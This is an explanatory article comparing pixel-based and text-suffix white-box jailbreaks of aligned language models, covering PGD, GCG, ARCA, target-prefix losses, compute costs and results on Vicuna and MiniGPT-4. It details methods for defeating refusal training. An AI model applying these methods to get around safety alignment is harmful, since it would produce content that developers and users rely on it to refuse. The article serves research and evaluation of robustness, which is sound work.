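# Adversarial images versus optimized text suffixes as white-box jailbreaks of aligned models

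## How a pixel attack and a suffix attack work on the same language model

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and other persuasion tricks. Since 2023 researchers have also found them by running an optimization algorithm on a model whose weights they have, searching for an input that makes the model start to comply. The algorithm can search over text, usually a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker appends to the request and that mostly reads as gibberish. If the model also accepts images, the algorithm can search over pixels instead.

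Both kinds of search came to prominence within a few weeks in the summer of 2023. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) and *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) used images to make aligned models produce harmful output, and both found this harder to do with text. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a text attack that worked far more reliably than earlier ones. This left it unclear how much of an advantage images have when both attacks target the same language model with the same resources.

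### Refusal training and white-box access

A language model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. To align it, developers train it on example instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). They also have people compare the model's answers, then train it to make the preferred kind more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For a harmful request the preferred answer is a refusal, and refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model Meta released in 2023, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases on a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions.

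A white-box attacker has the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and can use them to compute gradients. A gradient measures how much the result of a calculation would change if each number that goes into it changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the model's input.

### From pixels to embeddings

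Each token enters a language model as an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. To add vision, builders put two parts in front of a finished language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as follows. A vision encoder E turns an image x into n vectors, V = E(x), one per image patch. A small projector P maps each vector into the space of the token embeddings, giving Z = P(V). The language model, or backbone, then reads the image embeddings followed by the embeddings of the question q, written [Z; emb(q)], and predicts an answer as it would after ordinary text. MiniGPT-4, an open vision-language model (VLM) from 2023, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 32 image embeddings.

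An image embedding need not coincide with the embedding of any word. In the system that Lee and colleagues built around a backbone of 743 billion parameters, the average image embedding stood almost at right angles to the average text embedding on entry (a cosine of 0.02), and the model could still answer questions about pictures. What matters for the attacker is that encoder, projector and backbone form one differentiable chain, so a gradient can run from the answer all the way back to the pixels. (Models that turn images into discrete tokens, such as Meta's Chameleon, break the chain at that point.)

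VLM developers differ over which parts of the model they train. MiniGPT-4 froze its language model, Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. LLaVA, another open VLM from 2023, also started from Vicuna but fine-tuned it together with the projector. Freezing the language model protects its behavior on text but reduces visual ability somewhat. Nvidia's *NVLM* (2024) found a moderate drop on vision tasks for one design and cites poor results for the design with a small projector. Lee and colleagues write that in most current VLMs, the encoder and language model are trained together, but their own frozen system shows that the older approach still works at scale. It scored 56.8% on a hard benchmark of questions about images, against 42.3% without the images.

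### The shared objective

What the attacker wants is a harmful answer, and that is awkward to optimize directly. There are many acceptable answers, and to check for one the attacker would have to generate text token by token and send gradients back through every pass. Both attacks therefore use a stand-in. The attacker fixes a target prefix t, a few compliant opening words such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and searches for the adversarial input a that makes this opening most probable after the request r:

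L(a) = −log p(t | r, a) = −[log p(t₁ | r, a) + log p(t₂ | r, a, t₁) + … ]

The sum has one term per target token, and each term is calculated with the earlier target tokens already in place. One forward pass, meaning one run of the input through the network, is therefore enough to compute the whole loss. The formula is the same for both attacks, except that a is a string of tokens after the request in a suffix attack and an image in a pixel attack.

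The target t differs between studies. Carlini and colleagues used short toxic phrases. In their image study, Qi and colleagues used 66 derogatory sentences and no request, so the image alone had to make such text likely. Zou and colleagues repeated the request inside the target because a suffix optimized only for the first word, "Sure", could raise that word's probability with an instruction to forget the request and do something harmless.

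### Why a compliant opening carries on

The stand-in is only useful if a model that starts complying keeps complying. Carlini and colleagues and Zou and colleagues both reported that it usually does. Qi and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2024. They compared aligned models with their unaligned base versions, token by token, on harmful answers, and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let the aligned model write the rest, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as k grew. Forcing the unaligned base version of Llama-2-7B to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its compliance with harmful instructions from 68.6% to 2.1%. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

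Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Once a base model has the first words of a refusal, it already predicts the rest with confidence, so training on refusals has little to correct at later positions and the gradient there is small. Their proof assumes near-certain predictions, but the probabilities they measured rise sharply after the first tokens and then level off well short of certainty, which supports a weaker version of the claim. They also found that inserting a short harmful span into the middle of a refusal could make models comply, so the opening is a convenient place to attack but apparently not the only one.

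### Why a low loss can still fail

Suppose the target has ten tokens. Under one suffix, each token has probability 0.74. Under another, the first has probability 0.10 and the other nine have 0.925 each. The loss is about 3.0 in both cases. A model that always picks the most likely token will write the whole target under the first suffix. Under the second, it will almost certainly start with a different word, which for an aligned model is likely to be "Sorry".

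*AmpleGCG* (2024) traced failures of low-loss suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat to a badly predicted first token, while many suffixes with a higher loss succeeded. A lower loss still improved the odds of success. *Don't Say No* (2024) sampled 50 suffixes at every 25th step of a 500-step search, and the suffix with the lowest loss did not have the highest success rate.

A model may write the target text and still not comply with the request. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, Vicuna produced the abusive phrase the attack targeted, then said it was kidding and politely offered help. Their automatic check looked only for the phrase, so it counted this as a success. *AdvPrefix* (2024) found many answers that opened as intended but were incomplete or drifted from the request. Choosing the target prefix more carefully raised the same search's success rate on Llama-2 from 39% to 73%, so tests that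 use the usual target can miss much of what an optimizer can do.

The loss can also understate an attack, because a suffix can do more than make the model begin with a compliant opening. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) manually inserted that opening at the start of the model's answer, with and without an optimized suffix in the request. Many of the suffixes still made harmful answers more frequent.

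### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) came over from attacks on image classifiers with hardly a change. Its update, which *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper on a software library of standard attacks, gives for classifiers with a plus sign because the attacker there wants to raise the loss, reads here:

x ← Π[ x − α · sign(∇L(x)) ]

The attacker runs the image, request and target through the model once to compute the loss. A backward pass through the backbone, projector and encoder then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a 224 by 224 color image, this gradient has 150,528 numbers, one for each color value. The attacker keeps only their signs and changes every color value by the same small amount α in the direction that lowers the loss.

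The last operation is the projection, Π. If a value differs from the original image by more than the perturbation budget ε, the projection moves it back to the nearest value the budget allows. It also keeps all values within the valid color range. With ε = 16/255 and α = 1/255, a color value that starts at 100 can range from 84 to 116, and it reaches the limit after 16 steps in one direction.

The perturbation budget, ε, matters if the picture has to look innocent to a person, which it doesn't when the attacker uploads it personally. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise, set ε arbitrarily large, and ran at most 500 steps. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps, both with fixed budgets around a photograph of a panda and with no limit except the valid range of pixel values.

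### One step of greedy coordinate gradient

A suffix cannot be changed in small steps, because each position holds one token or another, with nothing in between. Zou and colleagues therefore built their greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attack around swapping tokens. They write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a one at the token's own entry and zeros elsewhere. The model computes the token's embedding from this vector, so the attacker can take the gradient of the loss with respect to it, as if fractions of a token were possible. Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token were at that position.

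The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every suffix position.
2. For each position, the attacker shortlists the k tokens with the most promising entries.
3. From all the shortlists together the attacker draws B single-token swaps at random.
4. A forward pass for each of the B altered suffixes gives its true loss.
5. The altered suffix with the lowest loss becomes the starting point of the next step.

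In the original experiments, the suffix had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps, with k = 256 and B = 512. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 640,000 single-token swaps. The shortlists contain 5,120 of these, and each step tests about a tenth of those. Each step changes one token, so each position changes 25 times on average over a run. The printed algorithm accepts the best candidate in the batch even if it is worse than the current suffix, so the loss can go up.

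Unlike GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. Zou and colleagues found GCG much stronger on Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same number of forward passes, despite this seemingly small difference. Qi and colleagues used an AutoPrompt-style text attack alongside their image attack.

### A toy vocabulary

Step 4 needs forward passes because the gradient's ranking of the tokens is not enough, as a small example shows. The suffix is one token, the vocabulary has five tokens, and each embedding has two coordinates (u, v). The loss is (u − 1)² + v². The current token A sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0). To estimate the effect of a swap, the attacker multiplies this gradient by the difference between the two tokens' embeddings.

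| Token | Embedding | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| C | (3, 2) | −6 | +7 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 |
| E | (−1, 0) | +2 | +3 |

C is the worst swap, although the gradient predicts that it is the best. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at A, and C is so far from A that the slope there has reversed. With a shortlist of two, GCG would compute the true losses for B and C and keep B. If the attacker could move A by 0.1 toward B, as PGD can move a pixel, the gradient would predict a change in loss of −0.2, and the actual change would be −0.19.

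*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies the same weakness in GCG. GCG's score multiplies direction by distance, so a distant token can outrank a nearer one that lies in a better direction. A rough ranking is enough for GCG because it makes the final choice by exact loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the true gradient with a learned prediction and leaves the rest of the step unchanged.

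### What a step costs

Let N be the number of parameters in the backbone and n the number of tokens it processes: request, adversarial part and target. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2Nn floating-point operations (FLOPs). Let a backward pass cost β times as much. A PGD step then costs

C(PGD) ≈ (1 + β) · 2Nn, plus the same two passes through the vision encoder,

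and a GCG step costs

C(GCG) ≈ (1 + β + B) · 2Nn.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, follow the usual convention of counting a backward pass as two forward passes (β = 2). This convention comes from training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the weights. An attacker who leaves the weights fixed can skip those gradients, so β is closer to 1. The choice hardly matters for GCG. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested 128 swaps per step and varied the compute they counted for the gradient from two to four forward passes. The total for large models changed by about 1%.

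With B = 512 and β = 2, one GCG step takes as much compute as 515 forward passes and one PGD step as much as three, a ratio of about 170. For a 7-billion-parameter backbone processing 100 tokens, that is roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per GCG step and 4 × 10¹² per PGD step. A standard GCG run of 500 steps therefore uses as much compute as about 86,000 PGD steps.

The encoder and caching both shrink the gap. The encoder, with 0.4 billion parameters and 576 patches, adds about a third to the PGD step and brings the ratio down to roughly 130. The request comes before the suffix and stays the same for all candidates, so the attacker can process it once and cache the result. The attacker can't do this when an image comes before the request, because every change to the image alters everything that follows.

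### Direct and universal attacks

The attacks described so far are direct attacks, which optimize a separate image or suffix for each request. The attacker has to repeat the whole optimization every time. For GCG at its default of 500 steps, this takes tens of minutes per request, according to *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024).

In a universal attack, the attacker optimizes one input to lower the summed loss over several requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. They started with one request and added the next only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all 25 from the start. Each candidate suffix needs a forward pass for every request in use, so a step with m requests takes m times as much computation, but the attacker runs the optimization only once and can reuse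 the suffix. Qi and colleagues' image was universal from the start because its loss included no requests.

The labels "direct" and "universal" describe how an attacker made an input, and a direct attack can also work on requests it wasn't made for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports that, of more than 1,000 suffixes each made for one request on Google's Gemma 2, most worked on over 2% of other harmful instructions and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Success on the request an attacker optimized for is still a different quantity from success on unseen requests, so comparing a direct image attack with a universal suffix reveals little.

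### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Suppose an experimenter reports that images jailbreak a model more often than suffixes do. The difference may come from the medium, or from anything else that differed between the two arms. To isolate the medium, the experimenter has to match at least the following:

- The weights of the backbone.
- The loss, including the wording of the target. The gain from a better prefix on Llama-2 is as large as many differences between attacks.
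- The number of adversarial tokens. A suffix of 20 tokens against an image of several hundred embeddings gives the image more room. Position counts as well: on two of three models, Carlini and colleagues found a text attack clearly stronger when its tokens came after the question than when they came before. Qi and colleagues avoided both problems by putting 32 text tokens exactly where the 32 image embeddings had been.
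- Compute. Equal step counts do not provide it. In the same experiment both arms ran for 5,000 iterations, and the text arm took about 12 times the computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for counting FLOPs, which do not depend on the hardware or on how well someone wrote the code.
- The requests, because some are much easier to get answered than others.
- The judge that decides what counts as compliance, and the number of answers it sees. A common judge searches for words such as "sorry" and counts their absence as success, which Zhang and Wei concede can err in both directions. Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute by sampling many answers instead of one.

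The weights are the hardest thing to match in a comparison of the two attacks. The comparison would naturally run the suffix attack on the original chat model, for which most published results exist, and the image attack on a VLM built from that model. The two attacks then target the same language model weights only if the VLM's builders froze the backbone. If they fine-tuned it, they changed the parameters that produce refusals, and images could have a higher success rate simply because the visual training weakened those refusals.

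If fine-tuning has changed a VLM's language model, an experimenter can still make a sound comparison by running both the pixel attack and the suffix attack on the VLM, so that they target the same weights. The results then apply only to that VLM. The suffix attack may perform differently on the original chat model, as its developers aligned it. MiniGPT-4 avoids this problem because it keeps Vicuna frozen, but the problem remains for LLaVA.

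## Vicuna in June 2023: text attacks fail and images succeed

Carlini and colleagues posted their study on 26 June 2023, a month before GCG appeared. They attacked Vicuna with the best text optimizers of the time and used PGD on three VLMs, including MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. The text attacks worked on Vicuna in at most 8% of cases, while the image attack worked every time on all three VLMs.

The attacks aimed to make a model use toxic language, because a program can check for that. Each trial started from a harmless conversation in Open Assistant, a public collection of dialogues between a person and an assistant. The attacker had to make the model's next reply contain a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The models picked the most likely token at each step, so the same input always gave the same reply.

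### ARCA and GBDA

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), a method for finding prompts that lead a language model to a chosen output. At each position in the prompt in turn, ARCA uses gradients to rank the whole vocabulary, computes the true objective for the top k tokens, and keeps the best one. AutoPrompt does nearly the same, but it relies on the gradient at the current token, which is a poor guide to distant tokens, while ARCA averages gradients taken at several random tokens.

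Jones and colleagues compared the optimizers on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using prompts of two to eight tokens and three-token toxic outputs. Some outputs may be impossible to reach with any prompt, so they also calculated success rates for only the outputs that at least one optimizer run had reached. On that measure, ARCA succeeded in 58% of cases, AutoPrompt in 29% and GBDA in 4%.

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced an older attack, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). Text is discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust it directly. GBDA instead gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives an average of token embeddings weighted by these probabilities, which the attacker can adjust by gradient descent, much as PGD adjusts pixels. The attacker then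 has to draw real tokens from the probabilities. These may fail even when the loss is low, because the model processed only mixtures during the search. Guo and colleagues therefore drew several samples and stopped at the first that worked.

GBDA was designed to fool text classifiers, and it cut the accuracy of a GPT-2 model that sorted news articles by topic from 94.8% to 6.6%. Fooling a classifier is easier than making a model produce a particular phrase, because any wrong label counts as success.

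### Thirty tokens inside a chat

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the attacker controlled the text right up to the point where the output began. A chat user can't do that, because the application adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. Carlini and colleagues kept this restriction. Their attacker looks for a string X such that the model's continuation of

P(pre) ‖ X ‖ P(post)

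contains the toxic phrase, where ‖ joins pieces of text and the attacker can change neither P(pre) nor P(post). X could have up to 30 tokens and stood either before or after the user's question. Even in the second case, the marker came between X and the reply.

| Model | Alignment training | ARCA, tokens before question | ARCA, tokens after question | GBDA, tokens after question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
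| GPT-2 | None | 67% ± 4 | 84% ± 3 | 16% ± 3 |
| LLaMA | None | 2% ± 1 | 61% ± 6 | 10% ± 1 |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% ± 2 | 8% ± 2 | 1% ± 1 |

When the adversarial tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA, which suggests that alignment helped. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA almost always failed on both models, and its success rate was slightly lower on LLaMA, even though LLaMA had no alignment training. So at least some of the difficulty lies in steering a model's output with tokens farther from it.

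The GPT-2 success rates are also oddly high. Carlini and colleagues expected the fixed marker to make the attacks less successful than in the original ARCA experiments, where they put the success rate on GPT-2 at under 40%, but their own rates were 67% and 84%. The attacker now had 30 tokens instead of at most eight, which may have more than made up for the marker.

### Robust models or weak attacks

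If an attack on Vicuna fails, there may be no input that works, or the attack may have missed one. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) addressed the same problem for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, which proposed testing the attack itself. They modify the defended classifier so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial version within the allowed distance, then run the attack on the modified classifier. If the attack fails there, its failure on the original is little evidence that the original is robust. For 11 of the 13 published defenses they examined, the attack that the defense's developers had relied on failed this test.

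In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) used brute-force search without changing the model. They tried every point on a grid covering a small slice of the space around an image, then checked whether a gradient attack confined to the same slice could find the adversarial images that the search had found. PGD can also miss adversarial images that exist. On one defended classifier, a single PGD run broke 63% of the images that some method had shown to be vulnerable, while the grid search broke 95%.

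Carlini and colleagues adapted the brute-force test to text. They took snippets from Wikipedia after which GPT-2 nearly always predicts the same token, whatever comes before the snippet. After "Barack", for example, it nearly always predicts "Obama". They put up to a million token sequences in front of each snippet and recorded the token GPT-2 predicted next. Occasionally it predicted a different token. If the sequence ends with an opening bracket, for instance, the model may close the bracket after "Barack". The researchers chose the rarest of these tokens as the target, and the attack had to find a sequence that produced it. They set the difficulty so that about one sequence in a million would work.

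Every test case had a known solution, found by brute force before the attacks began. The attacks could use 2 to 20 tokens, depending on the case, and up to ten times as many in further runs.

| Tokens the attack could use | Cases ARCA solved | Cases GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

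ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases, which is better than chance, but it still missed eight out of nine solutions. Trying 10,000 random sequences would solve about 1% of such cases.

A failed attack is therefore almost no evidence of robustness. Suppose you think a working input for some request is as likely to exist as not. An attack is certain to fail if none exists, but one with ARCA's pass rate also fails 88.9% of the time when one does. A failure therefore raises the probability that no working input exists only from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.889), or about 53%. With the pass rate for ten times the tokens, it rises to 59%.

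The same reasoning applies to the whole result on Vicuna. If a working input existed for every phrase, an attack that finds 11.1% of solutions would succeed about 11% of the time. ARCA's success rate on Vicuna was 8%, so a completely vulnerable Vicuna could have produced nearly the same result.

That calculation assumes the test cases are about as hard as the attack on Vicuna, which may be wrong. On GPT-2, ARCA solved 11.1% of the test cases but forced toxic phrases into 84% of chats, so its pass rate depends heavily on the task. Carlini and colleagues ran the test only on GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. They showed that both attacks can miss solutions that exist, but they did not show that any solutions existed for Vicuna.

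### The same phrases through an image

For the image attack, Carlini and colleagues used the same toxic phrases and again started from Open Assistant conversations. Each attack began with random noise and ran PGD for at most 500 steps. The third VLM was LLaMA-Adapter V2. They attacked two versions of MiniGPT-4, one with an instruction-tuned language model and one with a language model also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

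| VLM | Attack success rate | Mean ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Adapter V2 | 100% | 3.91 ± 0.36 |
| MiniGPT-4 (instruction-tuned) | 100% | 2.51 ± 1.45 |
| MiniGPT-4 (RLHF) | 100% | 2.71 ± 2.12 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 ± 0.17 |

The ℓ2 distortion is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, so it measures how far the final image is from its starting noise. If color values run from 0 to 1, a distortion of 2.51 in a 224 by 224 image means a typical change of about 1.7 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. For LLaVA, the typical change is about half a step. The changes didn't need to be small, since the starting image was noise, but they indicate how little the attack had to alter it.

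The attack needed almost the same image distortion for MiniGPT-4 with and without RLHF, and the difference was tiny compared with the variation within each version.

LLaVA was the easiest to attack. Carlini and colleagues call it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the mean distortions differ only by factors of about 3 to 4.5. They leave the reason open. LLaVA has a different vision encoder from MiniGPT-4. It passes on the features of every image patch through a simple linear layer, while MiniGPT-4 first condenses them into 32 embeddings. LLaVA's developers also fine-tuned its language model. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

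### How comparable the two attacks were

The jump from 8% to 100% is large, and the two experiments used the same source of phrases, type of conversation and scoring method, but they differed in several other ways.

The scoring counted an attack as successful if the model produced the target phrase, even if it then took the phrase back. This leniency helped both attacks, so it doesn't explain the gap. But it limits what can be concluded from the 100%, because getting a model to produce one to three given tokens is easier than getting it to carry out a harmful request. Carlini and colleagues showed a few longer examples. With an attack image, MiniGPT-4 gave advice on a violent crime that it had refused to discuss without one. They thought the advice was poor and attributed this to the model's limited ability. These were selected examples, and the study reports no success rate for full compliance.

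Images also gave the attacker more freedom than text. Carlini and colleagues chose 30 text tokens to match their image experiments, close to the 32 embeddings MiniGPT-4 makes from a picture. But 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carry about 450 bits of information, while an ordinary 224 by 224 color image carries about 1.2 million. The perturbation budget was too large to restrict the image search. A moderate budget would probably have made little difference, because the distortions were small, and even a tightly limited image can vary in far more ways than 30 tokens can.

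The position of the adversarial input, on the other hand, probably favored the text attacks. MiniGPT-4's standard prompt puts the image before the instruction. If the image attack kept to that format, it succeeded in the same position where ARCA had only a 6% success rate on Vicuna.

Nobody matched the compute of the two attacks, but the image attack probably used less. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 500 PGD steps take as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, plus the work of the vision encoder. One ARCA update takes gradients at k random tokens and then evaluates k candidates, which is equivalent to about 4 × k forward passes. With k = 32, updating all 30 positions once takes 3,840, more than twice the compute of the entire image attack. A larger budget might have helped ARCA, but it is very unlikely that ARCA lost because it had less compute than the image attack.

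That leaves the weights, and here the three VLMs are very different:

- **MiniGPT-4** is a fair match. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-4*, trained one linear layer between the vision components and Vicuna and changed nothing in Vicuna itself.
- **LLaVA** contains a fine-tuned Vicuna. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then updated the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images.
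- **LLaMA-Adapter V2** never contained Vicuna. Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, built it on LLaMA, unfroze the normalization layers and added a trainable bias and scale to every linear layer. It also feeds visual information into the early layers of the language model instead of placing it among the input tokens. The nearest text result is the one for LLaMA, where ARCA reached 61%.

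So only MiniGPT-4 allows a comparison of text and image attacks on the same language model. Even there, it is unclear which version of Vicuna the paper tested. The results table lists Vicuna as instruction-tuned, but the appendix's link for Vicuna leads to StableVicuna, a version with RLHF. The gap between the two attacks is about the same either way, because the image attack succeeded every time on both versions of MiniGPT-4.

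### The conjecture about better text attacks

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimizer might also make aligned models produce harmful output, and did not conclude that text is a safer medium than images. They based the conjecture on the image results, which show that some input embeddings lead these models to harmful output, and on the brute-force test, which shows that existing text attacks miss solutions that exist.

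Neither ground is enough alone. An image can produce embeddings that match no word, while a text attacker can use only the embeddings in the model's table. Thirty tokens allow about 10¹³⁵ sequences, but possibly none has the effect of a successful image. The brute-force test used real text, but on GPT-2, which had no alignment training. The evidence therefore covered embeddings on Vicuna and text on GPT-2, but not text on Vicuna. Zou and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on this study, supplied that missing evidence about a month later with GCG.

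## MiniGPT-4: image and text optimized on the same loss

Shortly before Carlini and colleagues posted their paper, Qi and colleagues posted a more closely matched comparison of the two attacks. Both attacks targeted MiniGPT-4 with a frozen Vicuna-13B, minimized the same loss for the same number of iterations, and put the adversarial input in the same place. The image attack reached a lower loss and made the model comply with far more requests. In the results by category, the text attack beat the most restricted image on some measures but did worse than no attack on requests about violence.

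### Sixty-six sentences and no request

The goal was a single input that would work with any request. Qi and colleagues prompted the original LLaMA, which had no safety training, for insults and kept 66 sentences: 21 against one gender, 28 against one race and 17 against humanity. The attacker then looks for the input a that minimizes

L(a) = −[log p(y₁ | a) + log p(y₂ | a) + … + log p(y₆₆ | a)],

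where y₁ to y₆₆ are the sentences. The attacker adds a request only at test time, after a.

The idea came from prompt tuning, which adapts a frozen model to a task by optimizing its input instead of its weights. Qi and colleagues treated the 66 sentences as a small set of examples of a jailbroken model's output, and expected the model to generalize from them to other kinds of harm.

Each iteration used a random batch of 8 sentences, so each sentence came up about 600 times in 5,000 iterations. Three of the four attack images altered the panda photograph within budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255, and the fourth started from noise and was unconstrained.

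### AutoPrompt with 32 tokens

For the text attack, Qi and colleagues replaced the 32 image embeddings with 32 tokens, which they searched for with AutoPrompt. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) originally built this method to find out what language models know. They added a few "trigger" tokens to a fill-in-the-blank prompt and searched for the ones that made the right answer most likely. With three to six such tokens, the RoBERTa model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt.

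At each step, Qi and colleagues tested 50 candidate tokens for one position, because 100 candidates performed about the same and took twice the computation.

Qi and colleagues report that the text attack takes 12 times the computation of the image attack, and a count of passes roughly supports this. A text step takes as much computation as about 53 forward passes and a PGD step as much as 3, a ratio of 18. Only the image attack has to run the vision encoder, which lowers the ratio. Qi and colleagues don't say whether their figure refers to time or to operations.

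The text attack tested 250,000 candidates over the whole run, almost as many as the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. If it missed good inputs, its search method is therefore a likelier reason than too small a budget. The optimized text also came before the request, as the image did, which may have hurt the attack.

### The loss curves

The losses fell slowly and were fairly stable by about 5,000 iterations, so Qi and colleagues stopped there. The text attack ended with a higher loss than any of the image attacks, including the one limited to 16/255.

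This is the cleanest result in the study because it compares the two searches on the loss they were both minimizing. It shows that PGD on pixels minimized this loss better than AutoPrompt on tokens. Some sequence of 32 tokens might still reach the same loss, since a greedy search also levels off when it gets stuck. ARCA, a close relative of AutoPrompt, had missed most of the known solutions in the brute-force test on GPT-2.

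### Forty harmful instructions

To test for jailbreaking, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, one of which, "X-risk", covers malice toward humanity. They sampled ten answers to each instruction and judged by hand whether the model had produced the harmful content requested.

| Input | Identity attack | Disinformation | Violence/crime | X-risk | All 40 (calculated) |
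|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| Image, unconstrained | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82.3% |
| Text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% |

The paper gives no overall rate. The last column is based on an assumed split of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions across the categories, which fits almost every percentage in the table.

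The unconstrained image beat the text attack in every category. Overall, the image roughly doubled the compliance rate, while the text attack raised it by only about 6 percentage points. The text attack made large gains on identity attacks and disinformation, but a drop in compliance on violence, to less than half the rate without an attack, offset most of them.

MiniGPT-4 was also a weak target. With a harmless picture, it already complied with harmful requests about 40% of the time, and with requests about violence about half the time, so an attack had plenty of room to raise the rate.

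Some categories are very small. If X-risk has three instructions, the text attack's apparent gain there is only two harmful answers, from 6 to 8 out of 30. The drop from 73.3% to 53.3% when the image budget doubles from 32/255 to 64/255 is also based on few answers. On disinformation, the text attack beat the tightest image by 68.9% to 58.9%, a difference of nine answers out of 90, and a single instruction could account for nearly all of it. The fall on violence is harder to dismiss, at about 39 answers out of 150.

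### Toxic continuations

For the second, larger test, Qi and colleagues used the 1,225 prompts in the "challenging" subset of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished texts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. Two classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, automatically scored each continuation on six attributes. The "any" columns give the share of outputs that scored above 0.5 on at least one attribute, and the other columns are from Perspective API.

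| Input | Any (Perspective API) | Any (Detoxify) | Identity attack | Profanity | Severe toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless image | 34.8% ± 1.6 | 29.1% ± 1.0 | 2.7% | 25.1% | 1.5% |
| Image, ε = 16/255 | 53.6% ± 1.0 | 46.4% ± 1.1 | 8.4% | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Image, ε = 32/255 | 59.4% ± 1.4 | 51.3% ± 1.5 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 7.0% |
| Image, ε = 64/255 | 67.2% ± 0.2 | 61.4% ± 0.8 | 15.9% | 49.6% | 12.2% |
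| Image, unconstrained | 66.0% ± 1.0 | 61.0% ± 1.5 | 17.4% | 43.3% | 8.0% |
| Text, 32 tokens | 54.8% ± 1.5 | 49.2% ± 1.5 | 7.0% | 40.4% | 4.4% |

The text attack worked here, raising overall toxicity by 20 points on both classifiers. It matched the 16/255 image on Perspective API and did slightly better on Detoxify, but images with larger budgets did clearly better than the text attack. Removing the limit brought no gain over 64/255, though the unconstrained attack also started from noise instead of the panda, so the budget wasn't the only difference between the two.

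The ± figures come from running the test three times. They don't seem to include variation between optimization runs, so a second text search or a second image might have given noticeably different results.

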